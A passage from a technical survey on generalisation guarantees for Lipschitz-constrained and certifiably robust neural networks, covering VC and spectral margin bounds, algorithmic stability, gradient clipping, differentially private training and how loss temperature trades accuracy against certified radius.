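Béthune and colleagues proved that training loss converges to test loss for 1-Lipschitz functions. This holds because, on a bounded set of inputs and for any chosen tolerance, there is a finite list of functions such that every 1-Lipschitz function with bounded scores is within that tolerance of one on the list. With enough data, the average loss on the training set is close to the true average for every function on the list, and therefore for all the others too. The result gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

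This argument fails for the zero-one loss because two functions within a tiny tolerance of each other can have opposite signs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a coin toss decides each label. For any number of examples, some 1-Lipschitz function matches the sign of every training label by zigzagging through zero. Its training error is 0% and its test error is 50%. With 1,000 examples, most of its scores must be smaller than about 0.001 in magnitude, so its hinge loss is close to 1 on both training and new data, and the gap in hinge loss is nearly zero.

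Requiring a minimum score restores a guarantee for errors. Béthune and colleagues consider a classifier that answers only when |f(x)| is at least m and otherwise abstains. They bound its VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, by

(3/m)^d · (volume of the input region)/(volume of the unit ball),

where d is the input dimension. The number of examples that guarantees a low test error grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

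For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. If m is 36/255, the smallest benchmark radius, then 3/m is 21.25, and 21.25 to the power of 3,072 is about 10^4078. The volume factor multiplies this by about 10^3466, because the cube of possible images has volume 1 and a unit ball in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about 10^−3466. The bound on the VC dimension is about 10^7543. Even at m = 1 it is about 10^4931.

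The true VC dimension is also enormous. A 1-Lipschitz function can give confident labels in any pattern to points at least 2m apart, and at m = 36/255 the cube has room for more than 10^5152 such points. (Béthune and colleagues state a lower bound with (1/m)^d, which is too high even in two dimensions because circles of radius m cannot fill a plane without gaps.) Real images occupy only a small part of the cube, so the number of examples needed in practice is presumably far smaller, but estimating it would require knowing the shape of that part.

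Because the bound does not depend on the network's size, Béthune and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be as large as we want without risk of overfitting, provided m is chosen well. For images, the theorem gives little support to this claim at margins large enough to be useful. Their other bound depends on the architecture. For a MaxMin network with W neurons, it is proportional to (d + 1)·2^W, which is about 10^304 for 1,000 neurons.

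### Spectrally normalised margin bounds

These bounds depend on the input dimension because their proofs have to cover the input space. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) covers the set of networks instead. Its proof combines the ramp loss with the composition rule.

1. Replace the zero-one loss with a ramp loss of width γ. The test error is at most the average ramp loss on new data, and the training ramp loss is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ.
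2. Measure the capacity of the class of networks, meaning how well its members can match random signs on the training inputs. The gap in ramp loss is at most twice the capacity, plus a term of about √(ln(1/δ)/n). If a class can match any signs, it can fit any labels, and a low training loss is then no evidence of a low test loss.
3. To bound the capacity, make a finite list of matrices for each layer, so that every allowed weight matrix has a close stand-in. Swapping in a stand-in changes that layer's output slightly, and later layers amplify the change by at most the product of their spectral norms.
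4. The ramp loss has slope 1/γ, so a wide margin makes it less sensitive to these changes. The list can then be shorter, which lowers the capacity.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the last term of step 2, the result is

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (B/√n) · (P/γ) · C,

where B is the typical length of an input and P is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The correction factor C is

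C = (Σ (‖W‖₂,₁/‖W‖)^(2/3))^(3/2) (sum over the layers),

where ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W, one row per neuron.

Under the product rule, a margin of γ gives a certified radius of γ/(√2·P), so P/γ is inversely proportional to that radius. The bound is therefore small when most training examples have certified radii that are large compared with the length of an input. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that the bound would be invalid without P, because rescaling the scores changes every margin but no prediction.

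The bound is much smaller than the VC bound for 1-Lipschitz functions but still too large to guarantee anything about a typical certified network. For example, a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and orthogonal weights has P = 1. Each row has length 1, so ‖W‖₂,₁ is 1,000 and C is about 31,600. The second term is then about 21,000 with B = 30 (about the length of a CIFAR-10 image), a margin of 0.2 (which certifies the radius 36/255) and 50,000 examples. It drops below 1 only with about 2 × 10^13 examples.

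Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights. If the predictions survive a lot of noise, the weights do not need to be specified precisely, and the bound charges less for them. Their main lemma limits how far the scores move when each weight matrix W changes by a small matrix U:

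change in the scores ≤ e · B · P · Σ (‖U‖/‖W‖).

The lemma bounds sensitivity to the weights, using the same spectral norms that control sensitivity to the input. In the one-weight network from the first section, with weight 0.5 and input 100, changing the weight by u changes the output by 100·u, and the lemma's upper bound on that change is 272·u. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound by Bartlett and colleagues is strictly better than their own.

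Neyshabur and colleagues also examined when such bounds are smaller than the VC bound for ordinary networks, which is about 10 · 1,000/√50,000, or 45, in the ten-layer example. Their own bound is smaller only if the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix is well below its maximum of √h times the spectral norm, where h is the number of neurons per layer. Orthogonal matrices reach this maximum. For the network above, the bound by Bartlett and colleagues would be about 141 even if B·P/γ were 1. These generalisation bounds therefore favour weight matrices that stretch only a few directions, whereas tight certificates favour matrices that stretch every direction equally.

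Part of this conflict may come from the proofs. Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound on the capacity that grows with P but does not contain C, so a better proof might shrink the correction factor. In their theorem, C can also depend on each weight matrix's distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the identity for networks with shortcuts, which makes C smaller for networks that stay close to the reference. A bound far above 1 may still rank networks correctly, and a later section tests this against measurements.

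### Stability under a change of training data

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm rather than of the set of networks it could produce. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every test point and any two training sets of n examples that differ in a single example, the losses of the two resulting models differ by at most ε on average over the algorithm's randomness.

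If an algorithm is ε-stable, its expected generalisation gap is at most ε. To prove this, we train one model on a random training set and a second on the same set with one example replaced by a fresh one from the same distribution. The fresh example is new data for the first model and training data for the second. The training sets differ in one example, so the models' losses on the fresh example differ by at most ε on average. Both models have the same expected training loss because all the examples come from the same distribution, so this average difference is the first model's expected gap.

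In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved that stochastic gradient descent is uniformly stable. Their simplest theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, that its gradient has length at most G, and that it is β-smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most β times the change in the weights. Each step size α must be at most 2/β. Their proof compares runs on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and random choices, and tracks the distance between the two sets of weights.

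1. The distance starts at zero.
2. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both sets share. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same function, and for a smooth convex function such a step cannot increase the distance.
3. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most α·G, so the distance grows by at most 2·α·G.
4. On average, each step therefore adds at most 2·α·G/n. The expected distance at the end is at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes.
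5. The loss changes by at most G per unit of distance between the weights, so the gap is at most

(2G²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

With G = 1, 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 100, and the bound is 2 · 100/50,000 = 0.004. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. Ten times as many steps would raise it to 0.04, and a gradient bound of 10 would raise it to 0.4. A small generalisation gap does not guarantee a low test loss, because an algorithm that takes no steps has no gap but learns nothing.

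If the loss also includes a penalty (μ/2)·‖w‖² on the weights, each step on a shared example brings the two runs' weights closer together, and the bound becomes 2G²/(μ·n) for any number of steps. With μ = 0.01 and the same G and n, the bound is again 0.004.

### Why deep networks fall outside the proof

Step 2 fails for deep networks because they are not convex in their weights. For the convex function w²/2, a gradient step with step size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9, so two runs move closer together. For the nonconvex function −w²/2, the same step multiplies w by 1.1, and 100 such steps multiply the distance between two runs by almost 14,000. ReLU networks are also not smooth, because their gradient jumps at kinks.

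Hardt and colleagues prove a bound for smooth, non-convex losses that lie between 0 and 1, provided the step size at step T is at most c/T. The proof relies on the fact that a run usually takes many steps before it reaches the example that differs, and by then the steps are small. The bound depends heavily on β·c. After ten passes through 50,000 examples, with G = c = 1, it is 0.04 if β = 1 and 8.9 if β = 100. Training schedules usually keep the step size much larger than c/T, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

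The gradient bound G is also a problem, because an ordinary network has no finite G over all possible weights. With two weights and output w₁·w₂·x, for example, the gradient with respect to w₁ is w₂·x, which grows without limit as w₂ grows. Hardt and colleagues suggest enforcing a bound with gradient clipping, which the next section examines.

A 1-Lipschitz network has a finite but large G. In the ten-layer network above, without biases, no layer receives an input longer than 30. Changing one weight matrix by a matrix of length 1 therefore moves the scores by at most 30, and changes cross-entropy at t = 1 by at most √2 · 30, about 42. The gradient for all ten layers together can be √10 times as long, about 134. Even if the loss were convex and smooth, the bound for the same 10,000 steps would be 72.

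The theorem also does not cover momentum, a running average of past gradients that most practical training uses. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses this case.

### Why adversarial training is less stable

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attacker can cause within a radius r of each example. The worst perturbation can change abruptly as the weights change, so this loss has kinks even when the original loss is smooth and convex. For a linear score w·x with the logistic loss at t = 1, the attacker reduces the margin by r·|w|, and the gradient jumps by r as w crosses zero. If one run has w slightly above zero and the other slightly below, a step of size α on the same example can leave them almost α·r apart, however close they were before.

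Researchers handle this with approximate smoothness, which allows the gradient to change by β times the change in the weights plus a fixed amount η. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this condition. For convex losses, step 2 of the proof then holds only up to an added error of at most α·η per step, and the bound on the gap becomes

(G·η + 2G²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

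The new term does not contain n, so more data cannot reduce it. With G = 1 and step sizes that add up to 100, η = 0.01 raises the bound from 0.004 to 1.004. This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't prove that adversarial training has a larger gap, since an upper bound can be loose.

Xing, Song and Cheng examined the problem in *On the algorithmic stability of adversarial training* (2021). In 2022, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues proposed Smoothed-SGDmax, a training algorithm designed for stability. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) continues work on uniformly stable algorithms in this setting.

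Two 2025 papers extend the analysis but do not remove the extra term. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers several agents that each train a model and share weights with their neighbours. It shows that, for convex losses, the adversarial step preserves the distance between two runs up to an error proportional to the attack radius. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark with a theoretical appendix, does not assume convexity. In its analysis, each step can multiply the distance by 1 + α·β and then add a fixed amount, so at a constant step size the distance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

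## Gradient clipping: what proofs and training runs show it bounds

The stability proof for gradient descent needs a limit G on the length of the loss gradient, and an ordinary network has no such limit. Gradient clipping creates one by shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold c:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

Clipping with threshold c = 1 rescales the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, to (0.6, 0.8), and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), clipping is almost standard in training large language models.

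*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed the rule to solve a different problem. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every position of a sequence, so a small change in a weight can change the output enormously by the end. In the simplest case, the network multiplies a starting value x by a weight w fifty times and outputs x·w⁵⁰, whose slope in w is 50·x·w⁴⁹. For x = 0.5, the slope is 0.14 at w = 0.9, 25 at w = 1 and 2,668 at w = 1.1. The paper pictures the resulting loss as a valley with one steep wall, where an ordinary step throws the weights far out of the valley. Clipping shortens the step without changing its direction, so the weights stay nearby.

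Mikolov had earlier capped each entry of the gradient separately. With a cap of 1, this turns (6, 8) into (1, 1), which changes the gradient's direction. In practice, capping entries and clipping the norm behaved similarly, and training was not very sensitive to the threshold.

### A cap on each step, not on the network

At step size α, an update clipped to threshold c moves the weights by at most α·c, but clipping does not limit how far they move over the whole of training. With α = 0.1 and c = 1, the weights can move a distance of 1,000 in 10,000 steps. In the one-weight network f(x) = w·x, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is |w|, so it could also reach 1,000.

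This worst case requires every gradient to be long and to point the same way, but the Lipschitz constant can grow even if clipping never acts. In the earlier two-point example, with inputs −1 and 1 and the logistic loss, the gradient has length 1/(1 + e^w), which is always below 1, so clipping at c = 1 never changes a step. Starting from w = 0, the weight reaches about 6.9 after 10,000 steps and is still rising. Brau and colleagues note that ordinary training produces a network whose Lipschitz constant is unknown, and this remains true with clipping. Limiting the constant requires constraining the weights themselves, for example by bounding their spectral norm.

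Pascanu and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict music and text, with and without gradient clipping. The music losses below are negative log-likelihoods per time step, and the text losses are bits per character.

| Data | Training loss, unclipped | Training loss, clipped | Test loss, unclipped | Test loss, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano-midi.de | 6.87 | 6.81 | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Nottingham | 3.67 | 3.21 | 3.80 | 3.48 |
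| MuseData | 8.25 | 6.54 | 7.11 | 7.00 |
| Penn Treebank (text) | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.42 |

Since both losses fell, they concluded that clipping fixes an optimisation problem and does not act as a regulariser. The generalisation gap grew in all four cases, for example from 0.13 to 0.27 on Nottingham. Clipping improved the results on new data because it let the networks fit the training data better. It did not help with gradients that are too small. On an artificial task that required remembering the order of two symbols, clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but training failed with or without it once sequences were longer than about 20.

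### Clipping each example or the whole batch

A training step usually averages the gradients of a batch of B examples. We can clip each example's gradient before averaging, or clip the average. The choice determines how much a single example can affect the step.

With per-example clipping, each gradient in a batch of B has length at most c before averaging, so replacing one example changes the average by at most 2c/B. For c = 1 and B = 256, that is 0.0078. With batch clipping, the change can reach 2c, which is 2 here. For example, suppose 255 of the gradients are zero and the last is 1,000. The average is 3.9, which clipping reduces to 1. Replacing the last example with one whose gradient is −1,000 changes the clipped average to −1. Per-example clipping would give averages of 1/256 and −1/256.

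Batch clipping takes less computation than per-example clipping, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) notes that it usually suffices when privacy is not the goal. Per-example clipping needs a separate gradient for each example, so a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix and a batch of 256 require 256 million gradient values instead of one million.

### What clipping contributes to the stability proof

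The uniform-stability proof tracks the distance between two training runs whose data differ in one example. Clipping bounds how much that example can add to the distance, because each run moves by at most α·c when the example is used. A random batch of B from n examples includes it with probability B/n, so it adds at most 2·α·c/n to the expected distance per step with per-example clipping, and at most 2·α·c·B/n with batch clipping.

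The proof also requires that a step on a shared example never pushes the runs apart. This can fail under clipping even when the loss is smooth and convex. Take the loss ½(w₁² + 10·w₂²) and two runs at (10, 1) and (13, 2), which are 3.162 apart. An unclipped step of size 0.1 leaves them 2.7 apart. With clipping at c = 1, the same step leaves them 3.174 apart, because clipping shortens the two gradients by different factors. Without that guarantee, the only general limit is that each run moves at most α·c per step. In the 10,000-step example, that limit allows a distance of 2,000, regardless of the amount of data.

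The last part of the proof converts a distance between weights into a difference in loss. Clipping does not help with this step, because it limits the size of each training step without making the loss any less steep, so two networks with nearly identical weights can still have very different losses.

### When clipping amounts to a different loss

Both gaps close for models with a single linear score, w·x. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* that clipping each example's gradient is then the same as training on another convex loss. Each gradient is the input x times the slope of the loss with respect to the score, so clipping the gradient to norm c limits the size of the slope to c/‖x‖. The new loss follows the original where the slope is within this limit and continues as a straight line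 where the original is steeper.

The new loss is still convex, at least as smooth as the original, and c-Lipschitz in the weights, so the stability proof holds with c in place of G for inputs of any length.

The resulting bound on the generalisation gap applies to the new loss, which can be very different from the original. For an input of length 30 and c = 1, the slope limit is 1/30, and the logistic loss becomes a straight line for every margin below 3.37. At a margin of −5, the original loss is 5.0 and the new one is 0.31. Training then mostly increases the average margin, as it does at a high temperature. Song and colleagues also constructed a logistic regression problem with gradients of length up to 1 in which clipping at any threshold below ¼ keeps the original loss above its minimum by a fixed amount, regardless of the number of examples.

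This equivalence fails with three or more classes. Song and colleagues proved that the clipped gradients of softmax cross-entropy are then not the gradients of any function that is differentiable outside a negligible closed set. Clipping each class's part of the gradient separately doesn't restore the equivalence. They add that clipped training may still reach a low loss in practice, but there is no single altered loss to which we could apply a stability theorem.

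### Faster training under relaxed smoothness

The standard theory of gradient descent assumes a fixed limit β on how fast the gradient changes, and the safe step size is about 1/β. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured this rate while training a recurrent language model and found that it varied greatly and tended to be high where the gradient was long. They replaced the fixed limit with

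curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁ · ‖gradient‖,

where curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. This condition is called relaxed smoothness, or (L₀, L₁)-smoothness.

The function x⁴ is (L₀, L₁)-smooth with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, although its curvature, 12x², is unbounded. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 10 and must reach 0.1. With a fixed step size of 0.04, the first step lands at −150 and the run diverges. A step size of 0.004 is safe at the start but needs about 3,100 steps, because the gradient becomes tiny near zero. With clipping at c = 10, the step size of 0.04 is safe and the run takes about 330 steps.

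Zhang and colleagues proved that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. Let Δ be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its lower limit, and ε the gradient length at which we stop. Clipped descent needs at most

20·L₀·Δ/ε² + 20·max(1, L₁²)·Δ/L₀

steps. Fixed-step descent can need a number that grows almost in proportion to L₁·M, where M is the longest gradient at any point with a loss no higher than the starting loss. With L₀ = L₁ = Δ = 1, ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000,000, the clipped method takes at most about 200,000 steps and the fixed-step method can take at least 84 million. With M = 1,000, the lower limit for the fixed-step method is only 157,000, so the theorems no longer prove that clipping is faster. The proven gain therefore depends on a starting point from which training could reach very steep regions.

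In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, clipping sped up training on both text and images. The language model trained best with a step size of 30 and a threshold of 0.25, which lets the weights move by up to 7.5 per step. On CIFAR-10, clipped descent matched the test performance of the usual method with momentum, and they report 95.2% test accuracy for a clipped 20-layer network. Curvature was clearly linked to gradient length in the language model but not in standard image training. The link appeared in image training when they used clipping and large steps, so they suggest that clipping lets training pass through rough regions that an unclipped run must avoid by taking small steps.

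*Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) attributes the speed-up to larger steps, since the step size can depend on L₀, which experiments have found to be thousands of times smaller than the fixed limit β. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions* (2025) extends the theory to convex losses with random gradients, and *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth Problems* (2026) presents a method that estimates L₀ and L₁ as it runs. Both papers study how fast a method minimises its loss and leave the generalisation gap open. Larger steps would loosen a stability bound, which grows with the sum of the step sizes.

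### The bias that clipping introduces

Clipping can also change where training ends up when each step uses a random example or batch, as most training does. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) showed that this does not happen if every step uses the exact gradient over all the data. In that case, clipping slows the start of training, but it preserves the gradient's direction, and gradients near a minimum are shorter than the threshold c, so they are not clipped.

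Suppose 90% of the examples have the loss ½w² and 10% have the loss ½(w + 10)². The average loss is lowest at w = −1, where the two gradients are −1 and 9 and their weighted average is zero. If each step uses one example and clips its gradient to a magnitude of at most c = 1, the rare gradient of 9 is reduced to 1. The average clipped gradient is zero at w = −0.11 instead, so training settles there, even with smaller steps. Raising c to 3 moves this point to −0.33, and raising it to 9 removes the bias.

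Let σ be the standard deviation of the gradients across examples, which is 3 here. Koloskova and colleagues proved that clipped training reaches a point where the true gradient is at most about

min(σ, σ²/c)

long, and that for some losses it gets no closer, however small the steps are. A larger threshold reduces the bias. A threshold can remove it entirely only if no example's gradient strays beyond some fixed distance from the average, as Zhang and colleagues assumed. In experiments with a quadratic loss and with logistic regression, Koloskova and colleagues confirmed that smaller steps improved the final result without clipping but not with it.

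Clipping each example's gradient separately causes more bias than clipping the batch average. In the example above, the average of 256 gradients has a standard deviation of only 0.19, so clipping it at 1 rarely changes it near the minimum. Per-example clipping gives −0.11 for any batch size. Limiting the influence of single examples therefore means giving less weight to unusual ones. Koloskova and colleagues cite measurements by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which under-represented classes had longer gradients, so the loss of weight falls mostly on those classes.

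### Differentially private training

Per-example clipping becomes part of a formal guarantee when training also adds noise. Differential privacy limits how much a single person's data can affect the outcome. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained networks,

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in S) + δ.

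A small ε means it is hard to tell from the network whether a given example was in the data. At ε = 1, the probabilities of getting the same network with and without that example can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of 22,000.

Abadi and colleagues developed the standard method, DP-SGD, in their 2016 paper on deep learning with differential privacy. Each step does the following.

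1. Draw a random batch and compute each example's gradient.
2. Clip each gradient to length c.
3. Average the results and add Gaussian noise in proportion to c/B.
4. Update the weights, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Clipping is essential because the noise must hide the largest change one example can cause, and without clipping that change has no limit. The proof holds without assumptions about the shape of the loss, so it applies to deep networks.

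Privacy also gives a form of uniform stability. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, we can apply the definition of privacy to the loss and to one minus the loss. Ignoring δ, this shows that replacing one training example changes the expected loss at any point by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The same bound holds for the expected generalisation gap. It is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.9999 for ε = 10. By a common rule of thumb, any ε up to 10 gives a mild privacy guarantee, but at ε = 10 this argument gives practically no limit on the gap.

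According to the survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), both the noise and the clipping make private networks less useful. The noise is large because it is added to every weight. For a single step with no random sampling, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, clipping threshold c = 1 and batch size B = 256, the standard formula gives noise with standard deviation 0.038 per weight. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has length of about 38, while the average gradient has length at most 1. Random sampling reduces the noise needed, and the noise partly cancels over many steps. Lowering c shrinks the noise but increases the bias from clipping, so users have to search for a good threshold, and the search can leak information.

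### Getting the bound from Lipschitz layers

Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, remove the clipping step by building a network whose gradients have a known maximum length. Their bound on the gradient for one weight matrix is the product of three quantities:

(Lipschitz constant of the loss in the scores) × (product of the later layers' constants) × (largest input to this layer).

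Here, limiting a network's sensitivity to its input also limits its sensitivity to its weights, provided the inputs have limited length. If every layer of a 50-layer network has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the later layers can multiply the first layer's sensitivity bound by about 107, and the noise becomes too large. At 0.9, this factor shrinks to about 0.006 and the network hardly learns, so the method uses layers with constant 1.

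Training computes the largest possible gradient for each layer, adds noise scaled to it, takes a step and then projects the weights back onto the allowed set. The projection uses no data, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and the computation it needs does not grow with the batch size. The projection relies on power iteration, which can underestimate the spectral norm and so make the noise too small for the stated privacy level.

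The bound can be far larger than typical gradients. For the ten-layer network in the previous section, with inputs of length 30, it was 134, and the noise has to be scaled to it even late in training, when the actual gradients are small. Béthune and colleagues use layers that preserve gradient length to keep the bound close to the actual gradient norms. They also suggest clipping the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which has only 2,560 entries for ten classes and a batch of 256. In two-class problems, clipping this gradient very tightly has the same effect as maximising the average margin, which gives large certificates but lower accuracy.

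One comparison of DP-SGD with a method without clipping used nine tabular datasets and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. DP-SGD scored higher on six datasets and tied on one. Most differences were about one percentage point or less, but DP-SGD led by 90.0% to 82.2% on a marketing dataset. The method without clipping led by 75.1% to 66.8% on the smallest dataset, which has 1,187 examples.

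The reported CIFAR-10 results use ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and cover several softmax temperatures. The table gives accuracy and certified robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of these temperatures.

| Temperature | Accuracy | Certified at 1/255 | Certified at 4/255 | Certified at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.22 | 44.4 | 39.1 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.74 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 13.0 |
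| 5.40 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 19.7 |

Even the largest radius here is less than half the smallest benchmark radius of 36/255. The best accuracy, 47.4%, is about half that of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network on the same images, although the architectures and training recipes also differ. Béthune and colleagues used no pre-training or data augmentation.

The privacy guarantee at ε = 20 is weak, since e²⁰ is about 485 million, and the stated ε does not include the privacy loss from their search over training settings. They also tried two attacks that guess whether an image was in the training set. Across the temperatures they tested, the attacks' best AUROC ranged from 50.0% to 59.8%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

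## Training experiments that vary the loss

In the private networks above, accuracy fell and certificates grew as the temperature rose. Researchers have measured the same trade-off without privacy noise, for standard losses and for several designed to improve certified robustness.

### One network at many temperatures

Béthune and colleagues took a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network with 0.4 million parameters and trained it on CIFAR-10 many times, changing the loss. They used cross-entropy with temperature t, the hinge loss with an adjustable required margin γ, and a Wasserstein-hinge loss,

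α · max(0, γ − m) − m,

where m is the margin. The term −m raises the average margin, as cross-entropy does at high temperature, while the hinge term adds extra weight to margins below γ. A large α therefore favours accuracy. Plotting accuracy against certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 gave a trade-off curve, and adjusting the loss parameters moved the network along it.

With the loss tuned for accuracy, the network reached 88.2% without shortcut connections, batch normalisation or dropout. This is lower than the 95.2% the ordinary network reached in the clipping experiments, but high for a constrained network of this size.

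They reported more detail for a second network, which had 1.6 million parameters and was trained without data augmentation. The figures below are percentages, and the last column is accuracy under a gradient-based attack.

| Temperature | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
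| 0.25 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 56.8 |
| 0.5 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 39.5 |

The best temperature depends on the radius. Accuracy peaks at the lowest temperature tested, while certified robust accuracy peaks at t = 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three radii respectively. The certificates become tighter as t rises. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, and at radius 36/255 these differ by 22 points at t = 0.125 and by 2.5 points at t = 4.

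These temperatures do not carry over to the 0.4-million-parameter network, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1. Scaling the inputs by 256 lets a 1-Lipschitz network's scores differ by 256 times as much, so t = 1 for that network corresponds to about t = 0.004 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

The best temperature also falls as the amount of training data grows. Béthune and colleagues repeated the experiment on fractions of the training set. With 1,000 images, accuracy was 37.8% at t = 0.125 and 33.8% at t = 4. Using all 50,000 raised these accuracies by 25 and 7 points respectively. The most accurate temperature was 0.5 with 2% or 5% of the images, 0.25 with 10% or 25%, and 0.125 with half or all of them. A low temperature needs more data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy, while a high temperature keeps the gap small but soon stops improving. Some neighbouring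 temperatures differ by less than a point in accuracy, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but the downward trend is clear.

A further test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, changed the temperature partway through training. One network started at t = 1 and another at t = 0.25, and both finished at t = 0.5. Their final accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. The final temperature seems to determine the position on the curve, so a single run with a changing temperature might replace a search over many runs.

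The experiment with random CIFAR-100 labels, where a 1-Lipschitz network fitted almost every training image, also shows that the choice of loss strongly affects certificates. Training with cross-entropy at t = 1/256 gave certificates at radius 36/255 for 38.2% of the training images, while training with the Wasserstein-hinge loss (α = 256, γ = 36/255) gave them for 91%. Both networks had over 99% training accuracy but 1% validation accuracy, which is chance level for 100 classes, so a network can have large certificates on its training images without generalising.

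### Where a limited margin goes

A calculation with two inputs shows why the temperature has this effect. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with a single score classifies both correctly, with margins of 0.1 and 1.0. With one score, each margin is also the certified radius. The table uses the logistic loss multiplied by t. The extra factor keeps the slope between 0 and 1 and otherwise acts like a change of step size. (Béthune and colleagues made the equivalent adjustment by halving the learning rate whenever they halved t.)

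| Temperature | Loss at margin 0.1 | Slope at margin 0.1 | Loss at margin 1.0 | Slope at margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.27 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The slope, given here without its minus sign, is how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin. At t = 0.1, widening the narrow margin reduces the loss about 5,900 times as much as widening the wide one by the same small amount. At t = 2, it reduces the loss only 1.3 times as much.

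Under a Lipschitz constraint, widening the margin on one input can narrow the margin on another. Suppose a change to the weights raises the first margin from 0.1 to 0.15 and lowers the second from 1.0 to 0.8. Both inputs are then certified at 36/255 (0.141), whereas only the second was before. At t = 0.1 this change lowers the total loss from 0.031 to 0.020, so training favours it. At t = 2 it raises the total loss from 2.29 to 2.34, because the average margin has fallen.

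A temperature can also be too low. At t = 0.01, the slope at margin 0.1 is only 0.00005, so training does almost nothing to widen that margin, even though it is too narrow for the smallest benchmark radius. This is consistent with the first table, where the best temperature rises with the radius.

### Building the radius into the loss

An offset sets the required width separately from the temperature. The loss of Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, the paper that introduced the AOL layers, subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score before the softmax:

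loss = −t · log p_y, with p = softmax((s − u·y)/t).

Here s is the vector of scores and y is the one-hot label. In the two-input example, an offset of 0.5 at t = 0.1 raises the slope at margin 0.1 from 0.27 to 0.98, while the slope at margin 1.0 is still only 0.007. Training then mainly increases margins that are below about 0.5.

Subtracting u from the correct score is equivalent to adding u to every other score. If u = √2·r and the network is 1-Lipschitz, the correct class still leads after the offset exactly when the certified radius at that input exceeds r. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already used this idea in 2018 for networks whose Lipschitz constant L is not fixed. Their Lipschitz-margin training computes L from the current spectral norms and adds √2·L·r to every wrong class's score, so training can lower the loss by widening margins or by reducing L. This method produced the roughly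 85-fold rise in median certified radius described in the first section. Training can still undo the choice of temperature by rescaling the scores, as in an unconstrained network.

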